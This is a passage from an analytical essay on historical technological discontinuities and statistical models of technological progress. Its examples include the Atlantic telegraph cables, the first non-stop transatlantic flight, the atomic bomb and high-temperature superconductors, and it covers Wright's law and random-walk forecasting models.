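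Book output is also a poor measure of printing technology. The numbers of monasteries and universities, together with the growth of towns, explain almost 60 percent of the variation in medieval book production per person. More monasteries could therefore have raised output without any improvement in copying. AI Impacts would have preferred a record of pages produced per worker per hour, but found none from before the printing press.

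Estimates of the change in productivity differ widely. One estimate is that output per worker rose about 20-fold over the first two centuries of printing. That is only 1.5 percent a year, so the change could have been gradual. Another attributes a roughly 340-fold fall in the cost of each book directly to the press, and that would probably be a large discontinuity.

The printing press supports the second pattern and, because of woodblocks and cheap paper, probably the third. It does not obviously support the first, since Gutenberg printed about 200 copies of his Bible. He may have made many useless versions before that, but trials in a fifteenth-century workshop are unlikely to appear in a modern dataset.

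### Choosing dates and metrics to fit

A serious objection to Korzekwa's patterns is that a researcher can choose the metric, the time window and the "first version" after learning how the technology developed. For example, the first steam engine was useful enough to sell to mines if we start with Newcomen's in 1712, but if we start with the steam-driven curiosities of antiquity, it was useless and many centuries passed before progress sped up. The third pattern is especially easy to fit to the evidence, because most inventions have some earlier relative that a researcher can call a notable advance.

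This objection weakens the patterns more than it weakens AI Impacts' counts, because the counts depend on a written formula and a ten-year threshold, although researchers still choose the metric and the trend. To test the patterns fairly, researchers would need to set the metric, the starting point and the minimum size of a precursor in advance, then apply them to technologies outside the original survey.

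One of Korzekwa's examples may depend on a wrong date. He says the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, dates from 1920 and followed two other processes from 1910 and 1912. But AI Impacts notes that factories had used the Haber process since 1913, so it must have been invented earlier. The 1920 date may come from a later measurement of its energy use. If so, the two supposed precursors may not have come first.

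AI Impacts originally concluded that the process was not a discontinuity, because it used about 60 percent less energy than a method from eight years before, and that method used at most half the energy needed two years before that. It tentatively withdrew the conclusion to investigate a complication in the data. On these figures, changing the date alone would not produce a ten-year discontinuity, because even if the 60 percent saving came all at once, it would equal less than three years of progress at a rate that halves energy use every two years.

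## Inventions that clearly broke the earlier trend

Ten inventions in AI Impacts' survey were clearly more than a century ahead of the earlier trend. Four carried people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic far faster than before. Two, the atomic bomb and a new superconductor, relied on newly discovered physical effects. The other four were unusually large or powerful objects that somebody was willing to pay for. The table covers all of them except the *Great Eastern*.

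| Invention | Metric | Old record | New record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structure | 13 metres | 62.5 metres | about 8,500 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 455 knots | 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of any object | 17 km | 42 km | 227 |
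| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a passenger | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 1,850 feet | 3,501 feet | 132 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Power by weight, relative to TNT | 1.85 | 4,500 | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 35 kelvin | 93 kelvin | 140 |

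### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, so the records are frequent and fairly reliable. The record average speed rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, a gain of about 0.22 knots a year.

In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives their average speed as 106 knots. The formula for a linear trend then gives:

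(106 − 26.06) ÷ 0.2213 − 9.7 ≈ 351 years

Grace points out that an aircraft could not enter the record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Aircraft reached that range in 1919, so years of gradual gains in speed appeared in the Atlantic record all at once. The airspeed record shows no jump around that date. The jump in the Atlantic record is a *threshold effect*, a jump in one metric that occurs when gradual progress in another passes a minimum.

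The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, which liners matched in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. The next table extends this reasoning, assuming that the speed aircraft could have sustained across the ocean rose steadily from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 knots in 1919.

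| If aircraft had first crossed in | Speed of aircraft, knots | Trend for ships, knots | Years ahead of ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 | 24.7 | 6 |
| 1907 | 46 | 25.6 | 92 |
| 1911 | 66 | 26.5 | 178 |
| 1915 | 86 | 27.4 | 265 |
| 1919 | 106 | 28.3 | 351 |

Aircraft speeds were rising by about five knots a year, nearly 23 times as fast as ship speeds. Each year that aircraft lacked the range to cross therefore added about 22 years of progress, at the ships' rate, to the eventual discontinuity.

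The crossing had obvious precursors, and people expected it. In 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered a large cash prize for it, according to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought Over* (2017). The war delayed the contest, but Bowen and Rodrigue describe how it also improved aircraft quickly. Grace reports that many teams prepared to compete once the war ended. The NC-4, a flying boat, crossed with stops in May 1919, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, according to Jettly's *Transatlantic planes*. Someone following aviation in early 1919 could have forecast both the crossing and its approximate speed.

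The first crossing had little practical use. Korzekwa notes that Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. But the record then rose by an average of about 1.8 knots a year until 1937, eight times as fast as it had under steam. No later advance in passenger speed, including that of the supersonic airliner Concorde, was more than 25 years ahead of its trend.

### The Atlantic telegraph cables

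Telegraph messages could already cross land almost instantly in the 1850s, but messages between Europe and America still went by ship. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* reports that steamship crossings fell from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s. The first transatlantic cable, in 1858, carried short messages far faster than steamships could.

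The cable was still very slow. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours, and President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer tried a higher voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. Accounts of how long the cable lasted range from three to six weeks.

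The size of this discontinuity depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length the group calls somewhat arbitrary, and finds that the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for ships. But at the pace of the Queen's message, 1,400 words would have taken more than nine days to send, and Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer.

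In *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 on a broader metric, the rate at which a link carries information multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts has not yet corrected errors on the page, but expects its conclusion to hold. A cable that carried a few words an hour over a very long distance was therefore roughly in line with the trend from earlier telegraphs. The ocean created the discontinuity, because a cable that reached nine-tenths of the way across would not have delivered any messages.

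The working cable of 1866 was almost 80 times as fast as the cable of 1858. AI Impacts puts it 1,335 years ahead of a trend that already includes the first cable. But the first cable failed in 1858, so merchants still relied on ships in 1865. On the trend for ships alone, the new cable was more than 160,000 years ahead, which mostly shows that nobody could have forecast telegraphy by studying steamships.

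People who followed telegraphy had plenty of warning that a transatlantic cable was coming. Engineers laid a cable under the Cabot Strait, off Newfoundland, in 1856. It later became the first link in the transatlantic system, according to Widdicombe (2025), who also mentions many failed attempts to connect the two continents. The date of a working connection was much harder to predict than its effect. Korzekwa blames the failure of the 1858 cable on its team's disagreement about how signals travel through very long cables. The 1865 attempt ended when the cable broke after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it.

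Grace suspects that the businessman Cyrus Field brought the transatlantic telegraph forward by years, since he led all five attempts and kept raising money after others lost interest. Without him, the discontinuity would have been almost as large, because a ten-year delay in the first cable would have reduced its lead over ships by only ten years out of about two thousand.

### The intercontinental missile

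Before 1957, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was in a piloted aircraft. In August of that year the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Grace estimates that such missiles cut the minimum delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend. The previous record in its data is 288 knots, set by an airliner in 1945. AI Impacts has not thoroughly verified the data, but even if they omitted a 500-knot jet from 1955, the missile's lead would still be about 455 years.

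A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, like a thrown ball. How far it goes therefore depends on how fast it is moving when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the longest range comes from an angle of 45 degrees:

range = launch speed² ÷ g

horizontal speed = 0.707 × launch speed

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second per second. To travel 1,600 miles (about 2,575 kilometres), the missile needs a launch speed of √(9.81 × 2,575,000), which is about 5,000 metres per second. Its horizontal speed is about 6,900 knots, about 24 times the old record. Record speeds had been rising by 18 knots a year, so even the slowest missile that could make the crossing in 1957 would have been about 350 years ahead of the trend.

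AI Impacts also calculates that the missile would have been less than a century ahead of the trend only if its horizontal speed had been below 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have flown less than 300 kilometres before hitting the ground. A ballistic missile needs high speed to cross an ocean because, unlike an aircraft, it has no wings to hold it up.

Grace notes, however, that there would have been no discontinuity if aircraft had reached similar speeds first. The jump required rockets to improve faster than aircraft, which they did. Germany's V-2 rocket reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and about 175 kilometres in 1944, and the R-7 descended from it. Somebody who tracked rocket speeds could have calculated when rockets would be fast enough to cross the Atlantic, and known that delivery speed would then jump.

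The missile was less impressive as a weapon. New Space Economy reports that preparing an R-7 for launch took up to 20 hours, and that better designs soon replaced it. Including preparation, an R-7 could therefore take longer to reach New York than an aircraft's 14-hour flight.

### Nuclear weapons

The best explosives went from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power in the thousand years before 1945. The best one on AI Impacts' list, from 1942, had 1.85 times the power of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had about 4,500 times. Its lead over an exponential trend is:

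ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ 0.001146 − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds this to about 7,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the advance because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery, while the figures for older explosives do not. Without the early gunpowder data, the group still gets more than 3,000 years.

Progress also became much faster afterwards. By 1960 the best weapons were about five million times as powerful as TNT by weight, which implies growth of about 60 percent a year from 1945. Growth had been about 0.1 percent a year before the bomb.

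Scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, in 1938, and physicists began to think a bomb was plausible around 1939. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, took three years, according to *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023). Estimates of the project's cost range from $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90 percent of the money went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

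The first atomic bombs released enormous amounts of energy, but they were not a cheap way to obtain it. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) gives the equivalent of 15,000 tons of TNT for Hiroshima and 21,000 for Nagasaki.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
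| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | 16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | 111,000 |
| Planned American weapons, 2013 | 400 |

These estimates are rough. One relies on the Nagasaki pilot's remark to an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million. The prices for ammonium nitrate and TNT leave out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts found no long record of the cost of explosives, so it had no trend to compare the atomic bomb with.

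In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) considers why cost might change less abruptly than power. If projects gradually become cheaper, people will start each one as soon as it is worth doing, so few new projects will be extraordinary bargains. She rejects this explanation for the bomb because nobody had considered building one earlier and decided it was too expensive. Even physicists had generally thought it impossible. She also notes that measuring energy per dollar may miss an abrupt fall in the cost of an attack, since one aircraft could now do the work of many, and aircraft and crews cost far more than the bombs they carried.

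### Critical mass and the size of the jump

Nuclear explosions involve a threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, particles that can split more atoms. If the piece of uranium is too small, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above the *critical mass*, the reaction grows extremely quickly. This threshold might seem to explain the sudden advance in explosives.

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace argues that this explanation confuses a sudden change inside one bomb with a sudden change in the history of explosives. Ordinary explosives also work by chemical chain reactions. Even if nuclear weapons needed no critical mass, they could have improved only during the seven years between the discovery of fission and the first test. Spreading about 7,000 years of progress evenly over those seven years would still mean about a thousand years of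 progress per year.

Her own explanation is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. In her list of energy sources in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel listed, holds 142. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen and the weakest nuclear source listed, holds about 584,000, and uranium holds about 81 million.

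A large gap in available energy does not guarantee a large jump in performance. Grace gives the example of jet-powered cars, which could ultimately go much faster than piston-engine cars, though the first ones to set records were only slightly faster than their rivals. The first nuclear weapons might similarly have wasted nearly all their energy. Grace gives critical mass a smaller role here, arguing that it ruled out feeble bombs because a device too small or too poorly contained would not explode at all.

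The writer Gwern replied that very weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy. Another reader answered that Grace probably meant power by weight, and by that measure the Davy Crockett was much closer to other nuclear weapons. That is a fair defence of her conclusion, but it doesn't show whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945.

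Korzekwa emphasises that the project's scientists had very little uranium and plutonium and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. With more time and cheaper materials, he thinks, they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. A commenter on his essay objected that the scarcity of material and the physics of critical mass both made a weaker test pointless. Korzekwa replied that the test device would have been larger and heavier, not necessarily weaker. For example, one early plutonium design would have been too long to fit in an aircraft.

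The critic then pointed to the Hiroshima bomb, which was crude, heavy and inefficient but still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa conceded the point but noted that the bomb contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which was a strong reason not to experiment. He contrasted it with the laser, which had a comparable physical advantage over older lights. Laser researchers could afford many attempts, and the first working laser was not very useful.

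Korzekwa's argument explains well why the first bomb was usable, but it explains little of the bomb's 7,000-year lead over the earlier trend. If the first device had been ten times as heavy as the Nagasaki bomb for the same yield, it would still have been about 4,800 years ahead. A device a hundred times as heavy would have been about 2,800 years ahead. Any nuclear explosive that worked tolerably well would have been a large discontinuity, because chemical explosives had been improving so slowly.

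### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. In 1911, physicists discovered the first one, mercury, which works below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). By 1973 they had found one that worked at 23 kelvin, and that record stood for thirteen years. Physicists also believed that BCS theory, the leading explanation of superconductivity, ruled it out above about 30 kelvin.

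In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. A related ceramic, YBCO, reached 93 kelvin the following year. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 58-kelvin gain put YBCO about 140 years ahead of the trend. YBCO was also the first superconductor to work above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) reports that progress averaged 5.7 kelvin a year from 1986 onwards.

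The 1986 ceramic was a precursor, discovered about a year before the 93-kelvin superconductor. It was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it showed that an unexpected class of materials could superconduct and that the supposed limit was wrong, so researchers had good reason to test similar compounds. Before 1986, they had little reason to expect 93 kelvin from either the temperature record or the accepted theory.

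Both the atomic bomb and YBCO closely followed surprising discoveries in basic physics. Grace is unsure whether such discoveries are especially likely to cause discontinuities. Her rough count is about 70 discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century. Probably most of them did not immediately give people a new ability, so it is worth checking for a jump in performance after a major discovery without expecting to find one.

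### Ambition and unusual demand

The Pyramid of Djoser began a short burst of building in Egypt. Within about a hundred years, five pyramids in succession had set height records, and the last stood 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. If the burst had come mainly from a lasting improvement in building methods, the record would probably have kept rising. Nobody could have predicted from the height of earlier structures that an Egyptian king was about to order one nearly five times as tall.

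The Paris Gun has a similar explanation. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Porter, 2021) recounts that in late 1916 an engineer at the German arms maker Krupp proposed a gun with a range of 100 kilometres. The army wanted it ready for production within 14 months, so Krupp based it on surplus naval guns. Shells fired that far also go very high, so the gun set an altitude record as a side effect.

The Paris Gun's shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody wanted one until Germany set out to frighten the people of Paris. The use of surplus guns supports this. Her article gives the previous altitude record as about one mile, which must be a mistake, since a balloon had risen more than four miles by 1803. The calculation of the gun's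 227-year lead uses a previous record of 17 kilometres. The gun did not affect the altitude record for people. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years in that record since 1800, Gagarin's flight.

The George Washington Bridge, between New York City and New Jersey, nearly doubled the longest existing span. Unusual demand and new engineering probably both contributed. Grace points out that the bridge later became the busiest in the world for motor vehicles, so the crossing was worth an exceptional amount of money. Its designers also relied on a new theory that allowed a much thinner deck without the usual stiffening trusses. Nothing in the earlier record of spans suggested such a large jump, but anyone who saw the plans would have known about it before the bridge opened.

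### Whether the old trend was the wrong guide

Korzekwa's critic argued that the whole exercise relies on the wrong evidence. The history of explosives could not have revealed how powerful an atomic bomb would be, but measurements of atomic masses could. When uranium splits, the pieces weigh about 0.09 percent less than the original atom, and the missing mass becomes energy according to Einstein's equation:

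energy = mass × (speed of light)²

Completely splitting the atoms in one kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, roughly 17 million times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb released less than a thousandth as much energy per kilogram of bomb, because most of its weight was not nuclear fuel and only part of the fuel split.

The critic is right about this case. A one-page calculation gives a much better idea of the bomb's potential than a thousand years of data on gunpowder and TNT. But it gives only an upper limit, and an observer can't use it to predict whether or when anyone will be able to release the energy. Before 1938 physicists knew of no practical method. In 1945 the Manhattan Project's scientists still disagreed widely about the yield, and some expected the first test to fail completely. A well-informed observer could have had about six years' warning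 from physics, but the project's secrecy kept most people from having even that much.

Superconductors show that physics can be a worse guide than trends. The supposed 30-kelvin limit implied that progress would stop, while the earlier trend implied that slow gains would continue. Both predictions were wrong, but the first was further from the truth. Measurements of a physical quantity, such as the mass of an atom, are safer guides than a theory's supposed limits.

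For the Atlantic crossings, the best guide was a different trend: aircraft range, cable length or rocket speed. Each was rising before the jump, and the distance to cross was known. Even the right trend could give the wrong date, though. The Wrights' longest flight grew from 852 feet in 1903 to 24 miles in 1905, and extending that growth would have predicted an Atlantic crossing by aircraft in 1907, twelve years too early.

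## Statistical studies of technology performance curves

Researchers who fit the same formula to dozens of technologies have found that costs usually fall, and performance usually rises, at a roughly steady percentage rate. They have also measured how far technologies normally stray from that rate. These measurements provide an estimate of how often large leads arise by chance, which AI Impacts' discontinuity formula lacks.

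### Competing formulas for falling costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. Each series gave the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit for 10 to 39 years. The two most successful formulas were:

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−m × year)

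Wright's law: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. In the first formula, which generalises Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips, cost falls by the same percentage every year. In the second, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 based on aircraft, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. People often interpret Wright's formula as learning by doing.

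Nagy and colleagues compared the formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each one to the data from before a given past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. This produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law did almost as well. They dropped a formula from Nordhaus, which combined time with cumulative production, because it forecast very poorly even though it fitted past data well.

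On average, forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly three after twenty. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If production grows by 20 percent a year while cost falls by 10 percent, then w is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 29 percent. Both laws then fit the same data. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

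The data therefore cannot show whether making more of something makes it cheaper. Cases where production changed abruptly are more informative. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. If that holds more widely, a sudden increase in production could speed up progress without any new invention.

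### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They started with 66 cost series, mostly from the same database, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. On a logarithmic scale, costs fell by about 50 percent a year for transistors, 10 percent for solar panels and 2 percent for milk.

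Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of σ. Each shock is permanent, so if a lucky discovery lowers the cost this year, next year's progress starts from that lower cost. By contrast, a researcher who fits an ordinary trend line assumes that the cost will return to the line.

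A forecaster who estimates the drift from m years of changes and then looks τ years ahead should expect this error:

error variance ≈ σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate over the τ years, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift. An error in the yearly rate repeats every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of τ. More years of past data make the second term smaller, but the first would remain even if the drift were estimated perfectly.

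Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks that tend to persist, so an unusually good year is often followed by another. They added a parameter for this persistence and chose its value to match the errors, so the improved match is only partly a test of the model. The way errors grew over 20 years is better evidence for it.

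Forecasts also became more accurate as they used more past data, up to 16 years, which suggests that rates of progress in these series were fairly stable. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no clear bias, while longer ones were slightly too optimistic. By contrast, the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which both expert forecasts and extrapolations tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

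Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme forecast errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. They also saw clear breaks in some trends, but judged them too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

This is reassuring about ordinary forecasts but provides little evidence about very large jumps. The 53 series contain only about 1,000 yearly values in total, and the thousands of forecasts reuse them. Even at AI Impacts' higher estimate of one large robust discontinuity per thousand years, the expected number in the whole collection is about one.

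### How unusual ten years of progress is

The random-walk model makes it possible to compare leads in fast and slow fields. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, the forecaster has ten years of past changes, and the forecast is for five years ahead. The typical error is:

0.15 × √(5 + 5²/10) ≈ 0.41 log units

An error of that size means that the technology is about 1.5 times as good as forecast, or about two-thirds as good.

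Suppose the technology is ten years ahead of its trend. If the trend is 10 percent a year, the lead is 1.0 log units, or 2.4 typical errors, and chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 2 percent of the time. If the trend is 1 percent a year, the same lead is only 0.1 log units, or 0.24 typical errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 40 percent of the time. Both cases meet AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, but only the first would be surprising.

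The example exaggerates the contrast because it uses the same shocks for both technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve slowly also improve more steadily, with σ averaging about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The last two rows below use that relationship.

| Trend | Standard deviation of yearly shocks | Typical error after 5 years | Ten-year lead, in typical errors |
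|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.15 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 1% a year | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 10% a year | 0.096 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 1% a year | 0.028 | 0.076 | 1.3 |

The tenfold contrast shrinks to about threefold. Allowing for persistent shocks would reduce all four leads by roughly 30 percent. Counting years still makes a jump in a slow trend look more impressive than a jump in a fast one, though by less than the simple example suggests.

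Steam engines show the same effect. Watt's engine was about 37 years ahead of trend, and the best Cornish engine of 1828 was about nine years ahead. With σ estimated from the relationship for modern costs, Watt's lead is about seven typical errors and the Cornish engine's is about four. These individual figures are unreliable, since records set by the best engine probably move less smoothly than modern prices. The comparison is still useful because it shows that Watt's lead, though about four times as long, was only about twice as surprising.

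At the rate explosives were improving before 1945, a new one only 12 percent more powerful than the last would have counted as a large discontinuity. The atomic bomb would have counted even without such a low threshold. If progress in explosives had been ten times as erratic as the modern relationship implies, the bomb would still have been more than 20 typical errors above the trend.

### Rates of improvement across fields

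Cost is only one measure of technological progress. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues studied the technical performance of 28 "domains", which are groups of devices, such as integrated circuits, that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. They plotted the logarithm of performance against time and used r², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how closely the points followed a straight line. In every domain, r² was above 0.7.

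They also tried to predict performance from the number of patents in each domain. The fit was very poor in nine of the 28, with r² below 0.5. In a 2014 working paper with the same title, Magee and colleagues concluded that Moore's law describes long-term progress across many designs better than experience curves such as Wright's law, which may be more relevant to a single design in one factory.

A high r² is weak evidence against a discontinuity, because a strong overall trend can easily hide a jump that contemporaries would have found astonishing. Suppose a metric improves by 10 percent a year for 40 years, with an extra ten years of progress arriving all at once in the middle. A straight line still fits its logarithm with an r² of about 0.98. If the jump is 30 years of progress, r² is still about 0.91. Magee and colleagues caution that even their best fits are only nearly exponential.

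Researchers had measured rates of improvement for about 30 technology domains, which together covered less than 15 percent of US patents. Singh and colleagues estimated rates for nearly all the rest. They divided 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 domains, using the overlap between two official classification systems. They then estimated each domain's rate from how central its patents were in the patent citation network, which had predicted improvement rates well in the domains already measured.

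Their estimates range from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages computer networks. At the slowest rate, performance improves by only about 21 percent in ten years. The fastest rates are the hardest to trust, because most are for software, and people have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The method also assigns each domain one constant rate, so it cannot detect a jump or an acceleration.

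### Steps, plateaus and replacement

Marketing researchers who followed individual technologies found much less even progress, such as the steps and plateaus in Sood and Tellis's 2005 study. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) expanded the sample to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, displays and car batteries. For each year, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale.

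They then built a model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology will stay on its current plateau and how large the next step will be. The estimates vary widely:

| Technology | Average wait between steps, years | Average improvement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | 19.7 | 12% |
| LED lamp | 3.6 | 40% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 | 42% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 | 260% |

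Sood and colleagues tested the new model on the last five years of each series. Its median error was less than half that of an exponential curve, but assuming that performance would not change did almost as well.

The two groups measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of steady trends in cost data. A record of the best product on sale stays flat until somebody sells a better one. Sood and colleagues also assumed that nothing improved between recorded steps. Many of the cost series are yearly averages, some for a whole industry, which smooth out individual launches. Five years is also a short test period for technologies that often go that long between steps.

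Some large steps only make up for a long wait, as Mill D did in the hypothetical grain record. Optical storage improved more than threefold at a typical step, but its average rate would have produced about as much progress during the eleven-year wait.

Technologies that improve irregularly can also produce a smooth record when one replaces another. In the following made-up example, three technologies do the same job, and the record at any time is the performance of the best one.

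| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | | 40 |
| 15 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 25 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 320 |

Technology A stalls after five years. B improves eightfold in five years and then stalls too, and C improves sixteenfold in one interval. But the best available performance doubles every five years. Someone who studied only B or C would report a discontinuity, even though a buyer who always chose the best technology would have seen steady progress.

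Computer displays followed a messier version of this pattern. According to Sood and colleagues, liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. Singh and colleagues write that performance often levels off for one component or one firm's products while the record for the whole field continues to rise. Koh and Magee reached a similar conclusion about energy technologies in 2008. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *No great technological stagnation*, they write that consistent rates of progress should make people hesitate to accept theories of clear breaks between technological eras.

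Replacing one technology with another produces a smooth performance record only if the new technology enters near the level of the old one. Liquid-crystal displays could enter this way because people could buy them when they were still only slightly worse or slightly better than cathode-ray tubes. Aircraft could not enter the record for Atlantic crossings until they had enough range, and by then they were much faster than ships.

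### Nordhaus's history of computing

Nordhaus, who reconstructed the price of light, also traced computing performance back to hand calculation. He found that progress accelerated sharply around the Second World War, about twenty years before Moore described the progress of computer chips. Chips therefore continued a fast trend that earlier machines had started.

Farmer and Lafond cite this history as evidence that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about fifty years or less. Their transistor series has 38 yearly values, all from after the acceleration, so their tests could not have detected it.

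A change in rate like this damages a forecast far more than ordinary shocks do. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 percent a year and switches to 40 percent, again on a logarithmic scale. If its shocks are typical for a technology that slow, its performance after one year at the new rate would already exceed the forecast by about ten times the typical error. If a forecaster treated this as a one-off jump and assumed 2 percent a year from then on, the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 30 nine years later.

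### Improvement before commercial production

Some technologies improve quickly before anyone sells them. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before any commercial production. Researchers made these improvements by creating new materials, changing manufacturing processes and making features smaller. Funk calls these technologies science-based in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), and explains that scientific advances help engineers find better designs before a product reaches the market.

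Wright's law relates cost to the number of units produced, so it cannot describe this early progress. The finding shows that deliberate research can be enough to sustain rapid improvement, though production may still matter later.

Early progress of this kind can also make a product launch look like a discontinuity. Suppose the best product on sale improves by 2 percent a year, while a laboratory device starts at 40 percent of that product's performance and improves by 20 percent a year. The device catches up in the sixth year, but its makers wait until the tenth to sell it, perhaps because it is still too expensive or unreliable. By then it is twice as good as the best product on sale and about 36 years ahead of the market trend, even though it improved steadily in the laboratory for all ten years.

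### Which technologies the studies leave out

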